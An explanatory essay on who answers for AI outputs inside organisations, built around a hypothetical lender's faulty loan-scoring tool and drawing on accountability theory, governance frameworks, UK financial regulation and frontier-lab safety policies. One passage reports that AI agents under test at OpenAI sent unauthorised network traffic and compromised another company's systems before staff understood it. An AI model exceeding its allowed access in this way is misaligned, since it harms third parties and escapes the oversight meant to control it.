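# Accountability for AI outputs from the board to front-line staff

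## What it means to be accountable for an AI output

Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and insurers, law firms, public bodies and AI laboratories use them to sort, draft and decide. An AI output is anything such a system produces that an organisation uses in its work, such as a score, recommendation, text, decision or action. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, which is often a different company from the developer that built it. Outputs can be wrong and cause harm. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) assumes that people keep their obligations for a task when they hand it to a system. Software can generate an explanation on request, but it holds no position in the organisation and cannot compensate anyone for a loss. A person therefore has to answer for the output, and the difficulty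 is working out who that is and what they must answer for.

A hypothetical lender receives 2,000 loan applications a day. An AI tool scores each one and recommends approving or declining it. Ten loan officers look at the scores and send out the decisions, 200 each. They are front-line staff, meaning employees who work directly with AI outputs or with the people those outputs affect. A team manager supervises them. The head of consumer lending, an executive, chose the tool and is its decision owner, the named person who answers for a use of AI and its results. A separate group of analysts, called the risk function, checks how well the tool works. The board of directors is above them all.

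Because of a defect, the tool counts only the income from the first employer on the form. A woman with two steady part-time jobs therefore appears to earn half of what she does, and the tool recommends that the lender decline her.

Responsibility, authority and accountability have distinct meanings here, though everyday speech treats them as the same. Responsibility is the duty to carry out or oversee a task, and people can share or delegate it. For example, the executive may delegate monitoring of the tool to the risk function. Authority is the recognised power to make, change or stop a decision without asking permission. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The loan officer who handles the woman's application is responsible for checking it. If he may reverse the decline without asking permission, he also has authority over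 it. He is accountable only if someone may later ask him why he let the decline stand and can impose consequences if his answer is inadequate.

### Accountability as a relation

That last definition follows Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens, writing about the European Union, complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

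The actor does not have to be a public body. At the lender, the executive could be the actor and the board her forum, if the directors chose to question her. She would report how many applicants the lender declined and why, and the directors would ask why part-time workers did so badly. They would then judge her, and might restrict the tool, cut her bonus or decide that she had done well.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who think a possible sanction is essential, since without it the actor is merely handing over information. The forum need not use its power, though, and another party may impose the consequences. Bovens prefers the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still get a complainant redress.

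The definition excludes some things that can be mistaken for accountability. A lender that posts its tool's error rate on a website is transparent, but it has not answered to anyone in particular. An executive who orders her staff to accept every score above 70 controls what they do, but nobody has to justify anything. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can hold them to account. The definition here covers only the mechanism, so an executive who has the virtue but answers to no forum does not meet it.

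She can also be accountable to too many forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Different forums want different information and apply different standards. A court will ask whether it was lawful to decline the woman, while the board may care more about the losses the tool prevents, so an account that satisfies one can fail to satisfy the other.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

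Several people could be to blame for the declined loan application. A programmer at the developer chose the income field. The risk function tested the tool before launch, on applicants with one job. The executive approved the tool, the team manager shared out the queue, and the loan officer sent the letter.

When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He thought the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask of each person whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they could have done otherwise.

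Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuses officials give in response to both questions. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is probably true at the lender, where ten people do the same job, but all ten could say it, and then nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. "I didn't know" is an excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. The executive cannot use it if she should have known that faults like the one in the income field were probable, even if she did not foresee that particular fault. "I had no choice" usually means that the official did not choose the range of options, but the official could still choose among them.

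According to Bovens, a forum has four options when many hands contributed to an outcome. A regulator could fine the lender as a body, make its chief executive answer for everyone, hold any member of staff liable for the whole, or establish what each person contributed. Fining the lender spares the regulator the work of tracing individuals. Bovens thinks the last option is morally far more adequate than punishing people by rank or membership. Thompson largely agrees, but points out that in a large failure the individual faults can add up to less than the harm. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch over the organisation's structure and repair it, which published schemes for dividing roles also attempt to do. He admits that this adds more hands, though with more precise duties.

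Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described a different problem, though he too starts from knowledge and control. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine goes on learning after delivery. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The lift had changed its own settings in use, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the result. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take on the responsibility.

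The lender's income defect is a many-hands case, in which too many people contributed. Several people each have part of the knowledge and control, and a patient investigator could piece the parts together. Suppose instead that the tool retrains itself every night on new repayment records, and one morning starts marking down applicants from one town. Nobody involved chose that or could have seen it coming. This is a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control.

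Researchers dispute how new and how wide the gap is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies could produce harm without a culprit well before machine learning, and that AI adds new versions of the problem and a layer of opacity. They also argue that there are at least four gaps, and that Matthias identified only the gap in culpability. A loan officer who cannot tell the woman why the tool marked her down has a gap in moral accountability. Citizens who cannot get such an explanation from a public agency face a gap in public accountability. A gap in active responsibility arises when designers or users are unaware of their duties to the people affected, or lack the means or the will to meet them.

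For a lender, even the culpability gap looks narrower than Matthias's lift example suggests. The executive cannot predict what a self-retraining tool will do to one town, but she can expect it to do something of the sort sometimes. She can freeze the retraining, test each new version or decline to buy the tool. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might answer for selling such lifts without proper warning, though not for the particular failure. Somebody can therefore answer for the decision to use the tool, even where nobody is culpable for a single output.

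### Overriding, halting and escalating

A loan officer who distrusts the woman's score can override it, which means setting aside that one output and making a different decision. He approves her loan, but the defect is still there when the next application arrives. If the defect affects one application in a hundred, that makes 20 a day, or two for each of the ten officers, and two odd declines among 200 applications look like bad luck. Conscientious officers could correct every case they notice and still leave the defect unfixed for months.

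Halting the process means stopping the tool so that it produces no outputs until someone restarts it. This prevents the next 20 bad scores but also delays the other 1,980 applicants, so a lender may well let any officer override a score but allow very few people to halt the tool.

Escalation means passing the problem to someone with more authority who, unlike a colleague hearing a complaint, must then decide what to do. Escalating doesn't itself change any loan or stop any tool, but it can bring the pattern to someone who sees all ten piles. If the officer's own superiors are the problem, he needs a reporting channel, which is a defined route for raising a concern inside or outside the organisation.

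The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes between overriding an output and halting the system. In Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one item covers deciding to disregard, override or reverse an output, and the next covers a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these rules are about how developers design high-risk systems. They do not settle whether a particular employee may press the button.

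The power a person needs depends on the work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) contrasts a factory robot, which might need a stop button, with a tool that assesses university applicants, where it may be enough that staff can disregard an output and forward the problem to the provider. The paper also warns of "pseudo-options", where a stop button does not work or a workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default.

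### Who can answer for an output

A person can answer for an AI output only if they have information about it, authority over it and time to act, and face consequences for failing to act. Recent papers list similar conditions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that control inside an institution requires identifiable people who have information, authority, independence and time, and who are accountable if they fail to use them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. It argues that the first three make an overseer morally responsible, and that fitting intentions make her effective as well.

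The four-condition test differs from both lists in small ways. It treats independence as part of authority, because an officer who would lose his job for stopping the tool has no real authority to stop it. It also replaces the 2024 list's intentions with consequences, because an employer can make sure that someone asks questions afterwards but cannot make people have good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests only that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. All these lists rest mainly on argument, though people do seem to experience the conditions as connected. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less of a cause of a drone crash, than those who had one.

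At the lender, the board lacks information. A risk analyst writes that the tool is accurate for applicants with one salaried job but that nobody has tested it on applicants with several jobs. A colleague condenses the note, an AI system summarises the condensed version, and the directors read that the tool is performing well. Hill calls this qualification attrition. Each summary may be reasonable, but together they remove the condition on which the approval should depend. This is still a theory; Hill did not measure it in any firm. The directors could restrict the tool, and a regulator might punish them for not doing so, but they do not know of any reason to restrict it.

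The risk function lacks the authority to stop the tool. If its analysts find the defect in their monthly check, they can write to the executive and recommend a halt, but the tool goes on declining people while they wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on this distinction when they ask who inside an organisation can stop a system, as opposed to recommending that someone else stop it.

The loan officer lacks time. He has the application in front of him, he is allowed to override the score, and the team manager will ask about his mistakes. But with 200 applications in an eight-hour day, he has under two and a half minutes for each, and comparing a score with two sets of payslips takes ten minutes. He will end up approving outputs without examining them (rubber-stamping). Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag, makes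 this worse.

The lender could add review hours, or it could sort its decisions into risk tiers, each with a set level of review based on the harm an error could do, and keep the ten-minute check for declines and large loans. Someone would still be accountable for the outputs that no officer reads. Hill observes that in automated operations, an executive may have exercised her authority earlier, when she approved the thresholds, and governance then concerns that policy and its exceptions.

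People can also notice a problem but understand it too late to prevent harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then the agents had compromised parts of another company's systems.

The executive fails on consequences. She receives the analysts' letter and has the authority to halt the tool and the time to act, but her bonus depends on the number of loans, and the board has never asked her about a declined applicant. She has the title of decision owner but no forum in Bovens's sense. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." They also argue that, whatever the outcome, a review should judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing. They warn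 that punishing only bad results leads to cases like the surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

That leaves the team manager, who passes the test only for the day's overrides. Every evening she has an hour to read them and reverse any of them before the letters go out, and on Fridays the executive asks her to justify any that look wrong. She cannot answer for the tool itself, because she has never seen the analysts' letter and has no power to switch anything off.

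## How responsibility is divided from the board to front-line staff

The lender has divided the work so that the analysts who find the defect cannot stop the tool, and the executive who can stop it answers to nobody. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, groups companies' practices into four arrangements: a chief AI officer, a wider role for an existing executive, a governance council, and ownership by the business units that use the tools. They differ in who approves a use of AI, who monitors it and who answers for harm.

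### The four arrangements

A chief AI officer is an executive whose whole job is AI. HSBC named its first in March 2026, and Deloitte's British firm did the same in June. At the lender, this officer would approve the scoring tool, and her staff would monitor it along with all the company's other AI tools. If part-time workers complained, the board would know to question her.

According to BSI, companies usually create the post of chief AI officer to drive AI strategy, speed up adoption and manage the AI budget. An officer whose success depends on adoption will find it hard to refuse a tool. Meanwhile, the head of consumer lending decides how many applications each loan officer must clear in a day, and a rushed loan officer will miss the income defect whoever approved the tool. The chief AI officer then answers for a harm that she only partly controls, while the head of consumer lending can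 blame her. Few directors or chief executives seem to want this arrangement. *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 625 respondents by the consultancy BCG, found that fewer than 10% of directors and of chief executives thought a chief AI officer should lead AI strategy.

Adding AI to an existing executive's job is cheaper. The usual choice is the head of information, data, technology or risk, who already has staff and a budget. She approves AI tools much as she approves other software or risks, her department monitors them, and she answers to the chief executive and the board. What she notices depends on what her department already looks for. A head of information will notice if a tool goes down for an hour, but may never ask whether it halves the income of people with two jobs. A head of risk is more likely to ask, but if he approves the tool, his own analysts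 have to check his decision.

Sometimes the existing executive is the chief executive. In the BCG survey, 47% of chief executives said they were leading AI implementation themselves. That puts plenty of authority behind AI, but it means only the board is senior enough to question how the work is going.

A governance council is a committee drawn from, for example, legal, risk, technology and the business units. Its members approve uses of AI together and can raise objections that a single executive would miss. A lawyer might ask about discrimination, and a lending manager about workload. But a committee that meets once a month cannot monitor 2,000 scores a day, so that work tends to fall to the unit that uses the tool. Some councils may also do little approving. BSI cites a survey by the publisher Foundry in which 83% of organisations had or planned an AI steering committee or task force,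 but only 53% had a formal approval process.

When harm occurs, the problem of many hands arises again within a council. If nine members approved the tool, each can say that the other eight agreed. The lender could avoid this by making the chair answer for approvals, or by having the council advise and one executive decide.

Under business-unit ownership, the head of consumer lending approves the tool, her own staff monitor it and she answers for the results. The lender's current arrangement is similar, except that its risk function does the monitoring. The advantage of business-unit ownership is that she controls the workload, sees the complaints and can change the process the same day. But her bonus rises with the number of loans, so the person judging the risk gains from taking it. Knowledge also stays inside the unit, so the mortgage department might buy the same tool and never hear about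 the income field.

BSI found little evidence that any of these arrangements consistently outperforms the others or is best at preventing failures. Companies seem to give responsibility for AI to whoever already has power, such as the head of information in some companies and the data team in others. BSI sells AI governance training that suits all four arrangements, so it has no commercial reason to favor one, but its conclusion is also consistent with how little anyone has measured.

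Some evidence supports having clear accountability of any kind. In KPMG's *AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), organisations with clearly defined accountability for AI outcomes were more than three times as likely to report established returns on their investment as those without it. This is only an association, and a company whose AI projects are already profitable may find it easier to say who is in charge of them. Returns are also a poor measure of harm, since the lender's tool could be very profitable while wrongly declining 20 people a day.

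Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, argues that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority. The evidence is indirect, because Smith surveyed 2,891 European leaders about how their organisations govern inclusive culture and then applied the lesson to AI. But the argument fits the lender, which has named a decision owner and still has the defect.

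### Disagreement about who the owner is

Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership, surveyed directors and managers about AI twice in 2026. The results suggest that many companies have not decided how to divide responsibility for AI, though the samples are small.

Jayne and Thies surveyed 108 people, only 11 of them directors, for their April 2026 report, *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not*. Five of the directors chose the C-suite (the top executives), five chose the level just below it, and one chose business leaders. Of the C-suite respondents, 32% chose themselves, 27% business leaders, 22% the level just below the C-suite, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal.

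In *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*, Gerut (2026) reported this as a dispute over ownership, and Jayne and Thies gave their own chart a similar heading. But the question was which leadership level needed the most attention and capability to manage AI. An executive could choose "business leaders" because those leaders need the most help, and still think the chief executive should be held accountable for a disaster.

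On another question in the same survey, five of the 11 directors put clear executive ownership and decision rights among the three most important factors in being prepared for AI, compared with 22% of the C-suite. Thies told Gerut that executives worry less about who owns AI because so many of them have something to do with it. To a director outside management, that can look as if nobody is in charge.

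The August report, *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (Thies and Jayne, 2026), asked 116 respondents, including 21 directors, whether their organisation consistently had clear executive ownership of AI-related decisions. Overall, 48% said yes, including 53% of directors, 34% of the C-suite and 57% of people below the C-suite. One director changing an answer would move the board figure by about five points, so the difference between 53% and 57% means very little. The lower C-suite figure is more interesting, although it is based on fewer than 40 people. The published results also do not match directors with executives from the same company, so some of the gap may reflect differences between companies.

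Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, suggests that the executives closest to the implementation are the least convinced that anyone owns it. This is doubtful, because the managers below them presumably do much of the implementing, and they were the most confident that someone does. A simpler explanation is that top executives see when two colleagues claim the same decision or both avoid it. Respondents reported clear ownership more often where they thought the senior team worked well together (56% against 30%), but the same people rated both, and a discontented manager would probably give low ratings to both.

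Shared responsibility seems to be normal in large companies. KPMG (2026) surveyed 204 American business leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion and found that the chief executive, executive committees and the wider C-suite typically share responsibility for AI-informed decisions. Sharing need not do harm if somebody writes down who is responsible for what. Yet when Thies and Jayne asked respondents for the most significant changes that AI was driving, 42% chose data governance and infrastructure, and only 11% chose decision rights and accountability.

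### The three lines model

Banks and insurers commonly document this division of responsibility with the three lines model, which sorts people by their distance from the decision. Operating units, the first line, make the decisions and manage the resulting risks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise, test and challenge. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both groups and report to the board, so that the executives they examine cannot suppress their findings. *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2020) allows the operating and risk roles to overlap but keeps audit independent of management.

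The loan officers, the team manager and the head of consumer lending belong to the operating unit. They manage the risk of the tool's mistakes even though a developer built it, because they chose to use it and they send the letters. The risk function does the monthly check. Internal audit would ask whether that check included people with several jobs and what the executive did with the analysts' letter, but it would not score any applicants again.

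AI makes this division harder to maintain. Few employees know how to test a scoring tool, so the analysts who help set it up may also check it later. Audit is also slow compared with an automated process. If the lender audits each tool once a year, the income defect could affect 5,000 applications (20 a day for 250 working days) before an auditor looks at the tool.

The model's record in banking is also worrying. *Changing Banking for Good* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013), a review of British banks after the financial crisis, concluded that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities between the lines, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money, a problem the lender's analysts share.

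### A responsibility matrix for the lender

The three lines place people in groups, while a responsibility matrix assigns individual tasks. For each task, it shows who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for it, who is consulted beforehand and who is informed, so it is often called a RACI matrix. Several people can do the work, but only one should be accountable for it. The version below adds a column to the standard matrix for the forum in Bovens's sense.

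| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool for a type of loan | Lending staff | Head of consumer lending | Risk function, loan officers | Internal audit | Board |
| Test the tool each month | Risk analysts | Head of risk | Developer, loan officers | Head of consumer lending, board | Board |
| Override one score | Loan officer | Team manager | Nobody | Risk function | Head of consumer lending |
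| Halt the tool | Risk analyst on duty | Head of risk | Nobody | Head of consumer lending, team manager | Board |
| Find and compensate people wrongly declined | Team manager, loan officers | Head of consumer lending | Lawyers, risk function | Applicants, board | Board |

Three entries would change how the income defect is handled. The risk function is told about every override, so someone can notice that ten officers are correcting the same mistake. The board and the executive both receive the monthly test results, so the executive can no longer ignore them. The head of risk is accountable for halting the tool, so his analysts do not have to wait for the executive's reply.

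A matrix can easily become a formality. Companies write "IT" or "the business" where a person's name should be, or name two people as accountable, so that each relies on the other. They also add people to the consulted column to keep them happy, and every addition delays the decision. A lender with hundreds of tools could use the fullest version only for tools in its highest risk tiers. Even a careful matrix records only how the lender intends to divide responsibility, and practice may differ.

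### What ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST require

Two widely used frameworks cover roles, and neither prescribes a particular structure. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The standard requires top management to assign and communicate the relevant responsibilities and authorities. In particular, top management must make someone responsible for keeping the company's AI management system in line with the standard and for reporting back on its performance.

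An annex lists further controls, which a company must either adopt or give reasons for leaving out. They include defining AI roles to suit the company's needs, setting up a way for people to report concerns, and dividing responsibilities between the company, its suppliers and its customers. The lender, for example, should know before anything goes wrong whether it or the developer has to test the income field. As BSI points out, the standard does not require a dedicated AI executive, so a company with any of the four arrangements could obtain a certificate.

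The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Of the framework's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), Govern contains most of the material on roles. An organisation that follows the framework documents roles and lines of communication clearly enough for everyone to understand them, and trains its staff and partners for their duties. It also distinguishes the roles in working with an AI system and in overseeing it. Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. At the lender, that would stop the head of consumer lending from treating approval of the tool as a technical matter for the analysts.

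The lender could satisfy much of this on paper with few changes, because it already has an owner, a monitoring team and a monthly report. A certification auditor might well ask why nobody acted on the analysts' letter, because the standard requires a company to correct the failures it finds in its management system. But the auditor can only withhold a certificate, and NIST cannot penalise a lender for ignoring its voluntary framework.

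### Named accountability in British finance

British financial regulation does provide a forum that can punish individuals. The same parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, starting with banks in 2016, and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms, including consumer lenders.

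The most senior people need a regulator's approval before they start, and each has a written statement of what they are responsible for. Below them, the firm itself certifies every year that staff who could cause significant harm in their jobs are fit to do them. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and due care, apply to almost everyone else in the business.

A regulator can act against a senior manager if it can prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened, and that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Suppose the lender is British, its head of consumer lending is a senior manager, and the income defect led the lender to break a rule. The regulator would ask what she did after the analysts wrote to her, and their letter would be the main evidence against her. It would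 not need to show that she knew how the tool read the form.

An executive can be held personally responsible for how a firm manages a technology supplier, as a case from before the current wave of AI shows. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive whose firm deploys an AI tool could face similar criticism for accepting the developer's word about it.

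The regime has no separate senior manager role for AI. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators asked in 2022 whether it should. Their 2023 feedback statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, reported that most respondents thought existing structures were enough, though many respondents were firms that would have had to fill the post. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, said in its *AI Update* (2024) that a firm's use of AI already falls within its senior managers' responsibilities. In September 2025, it confirmed it planned no extra rules for AI.

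Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, which took effect in May 2024, banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital must give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk, including the risk from AI models.

Managers cannot tell from any of this how much checking is enough. The House of Commons Treasury Committee (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. The request is reasonable, because the head of consumer lending is responsible for the tool under her statement of responsibilities but has no guidance on whether a monthly accuracy test counts as a reasonable step.

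### Executive roles at AI laboratories

AI laboratories must also divide responsibility for deciding whether to train or release a model that might help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published policies on such risks. At Anthropic, a named officer can approve these decisions, while at OpenAI a group makes recommendations on them.

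Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, revised in July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the work has enough resources. The post dates from the first version of the policy, in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

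Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. The company's own experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

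At Anthropic, one officer approves a deployment, interprets the rules that apply to it and receives reports that the company has broken them. The three lines model would divide those jobs. Anthropic does have some checks on the officer. Staff can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and reports about the officer must also go to a board member. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good.

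The 2026 revisions gave the Trust more oversight of risk reports but narrowed the promise of unredacted access for staff. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising a fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises one to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions.

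At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, does the comparable work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Like the lender's risk function, the group can advise stopping a deployment but cannot order it. It can recommend approving a deployment, testing the model further or strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

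OpenAI has been rewriting this framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the work began after a model called Astra neared the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training safety as still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still included the advisory group and the board committee in its account of how the company reviews risk decisions.

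The Financial Times and OpenAI also disagree about who does the assessments that reach the group. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior staff into teams for particular threats. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI has moved some way towards ownership by separate units, whereas on the company's account one person still oversees all of those assessments.

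In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has yet ruled on the claim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, in the same week, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all outside organisations, deep access to its internal models and systems. Their work partly resembles internal audit, but OpenAI chose them, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

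### What companies disclose

AI laboratories publish their arrangements in unusual detail, but *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, found that most other companies publish very little. It used public information on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The most common accountability arrangement was board or committee oversight of AI, at 40%. Responsibility for ethical impacts could be traced at 15.4% of the companies, 12.4% had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.3% had a mechanism for complaints about AI. The figures BSI cites for board and human oversight come from this study, so they are not separate evidence.

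The study mostly measures disclosure, so a company that publishes no policy may still have one. A bank, for example, may have detailed rules on when a loan officer can override a score and see no reason to publish them. A company can also announce that a committee oversees AI even if the committee does very little. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that companies refer to policies and committees more often than they give evidence of monitoring, dedicated resources or routes for escalation.

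Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the complaints figure. A company can follow its override rules without publishing them, but a customer complaints mechanism is of little use to a declined applicant who cannot find out that it exists.

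## What the board must know and decide

In the responsibility matrix, the board is the forum for four of the lender's five tasks, but directors can ask only about what they are told. They never see an application, and they get a page or two of figures on the 40,000 scores the tool produces in a month of 20 working days, after several people have chosen what to leave out.

### How information reaches the directors

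The loan officers know most about individual cases. One of them may notice that a woman's payslips add up to twice the income on his screen, but he usually records only an override, perhaps with a short reason. The risk analysts know more about the tool as a whole. Each month, they recheck a sample of scores against the applicants' documents, because repayment records reveal only some of the tool's mistakes. The lender finds out when someone it approved defaults, but not when someone it declined would have repaid.

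The team manager then adds up the overrides, the risk function turns its sample into an error rate, and the head of consumer lending puts both figures into a report that also covers sales, losses and staffing. The income defect disappears from the reporting even if nobody lies. The totals leave out the officer's reason, and the analysts' warning about people with several jobs is lost through what Hill calls qualification attrition.

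The lender could require the analysts' conditions to appear in their own words, next to the error rate. A longer report would not necessarily help. Hill points out that a very short summary can keep the assumptions, doubts and dissent behind a recommendation, while a long one can bury the condition on which it depends.

AI may soon add another step to how information reaches directors. Most directors seem to make little use of it for board work, but Henderson and Smith, in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, suggest that boards try internal AI tools to help them digest information. Such a tool might help a director find one paragraph in 400 pages, but it cannot restore what an executive left out, and it may well omit more.

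Directors should not decide individual applications. They can set the highest error rate they will accept for any group, restrict the tool to applicants with one job, pay for more review hours, or order the lender to review past declines. They can also change the executive's bonus or replace her. These decisions require different facts. Directors need error rates by group to decide whether to restrict the tool, while judging the executive requires knowing that she left the analysts' letter unanswered.

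### How an average hides the income defect

Suppose that 39,200 of the month's 40,000 applicants have one job and 800 have several. The tool makes a wrong recommendation for 2% of those with one job. Because of the income defect, it wrongly recommends declining half of those with several jobs, who are the 20 people a day mentioned earlier.

| Applicants | Applications | Wrong recommendations | Error rate |
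|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 39,200 | 784 | 2% |
| Several jobs | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Everyone | 40,000 | 1,184 | 3% |

If the directors see only the bottom row, they will read that the tool is right 97% of the time. If they have set an error limit of 4%, the tool passes, even though it is right no more than half the time for people with several jobs.

The average can improve while nothing changes for those people. Suppose the developer sends an update that halves the errors for applicants with one job, from 784 to 392. Total errors would fall to 792, a rate of about 2%. The directors would read that errors had dropped by a third, but the tool would still be wrong about 400 of the other applicants each month.

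Someone also has to think of splitting the figures by number of jobs. A random sample of 500 applications would contain about ten people with several jobs, and the tool would be wrong about five of them. An analyst who sorted the sample by number of jobs would probably notice this, but one who sorted it by age or region might well miss it and report about 15 errors in 500. To measure the problem properly, the analysts would have to check extra applications from people with several jobs.

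### A monthly report for the lender

A company can be among the 40% that disclose board or committee oversight of AI and still give its directors only a single average. The lender's report would be more useful if it showed each total with the detail directors need to act on it.

| Item | Total this month | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 2% for people with one job, 50% for people with several |
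| Overrides | 240 | 80 concern people with several jobs |
| Halts | None | The analysts recommended one 45 days ago |
| Open concerns | 3 | The oldest is the analysts' letter, unanswered for 45 days |
| Incidents | 1 | An ombudsman upheld a complaint from a woman with two jobs |
| Exceptions granted | 1 | Staff may use the tool for people with several jobs before anyone has tested it on them, with no end date |

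By itself, the override rate of 0.6% could mean either that the tool is good or that the officers are not checking its scores, so it needs to be read alongside the error rate. The tool made roughly 1,184 mistakes and the officers overrode 240 scores, so even if every override was correct, about four in five mistakes got through. A third of the overrides concern 2% of the applicants, which suggests looking more closely at the scores for that group.

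The age of open concerns matters more than their number. Three concerns in a month may only mean that staff are willing to speak up, but a letter that has waited 45 days means the executive has not made a decision. An exception is permission to depart from the lender's own rules, and without an end date it tends to become standard practice. The head of risk should send this report directly to the board, with a copy to the head of consumer lending, whose bonus depends on the number of loans.

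### The Delaware duty of oversight

If the lender is a Delaware corporation, as many large American companies are, the law requires its directors to oversee it, and shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf if they do not. Any damages go to the company, so the woman with two jobs would get nothing from such a case.

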